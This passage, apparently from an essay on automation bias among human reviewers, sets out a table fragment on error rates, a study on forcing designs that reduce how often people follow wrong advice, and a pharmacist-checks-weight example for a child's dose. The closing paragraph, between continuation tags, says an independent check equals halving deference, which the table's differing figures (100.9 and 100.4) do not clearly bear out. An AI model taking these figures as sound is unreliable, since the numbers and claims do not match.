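| Halve deference | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1³ | 100.9 |
| Add an independent check that catches half of all errors | 0.2008 × 0.5 | 100.4 |

Making the three reviewers twice as careful helps as little as adding a fourth, because neither change reduces how often they all defer to the automation at once. In Buçinca's study, participants followed wrong advice 48% of the time with forcing designs, compared with 64% without them, a reduction of about a quarter. Whether doctors or lawyers would change as much is unknown.

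Adding an independent check that misses half of all errors works as well as halving deference among the three reviewers. For the six-year-old boy, that check could be a pharmacist who asks for a new weight before approving the dose, even if the ward supplies one only half the time. A pharmacist who always used the weight on file would be a fourth deferential reviewer.
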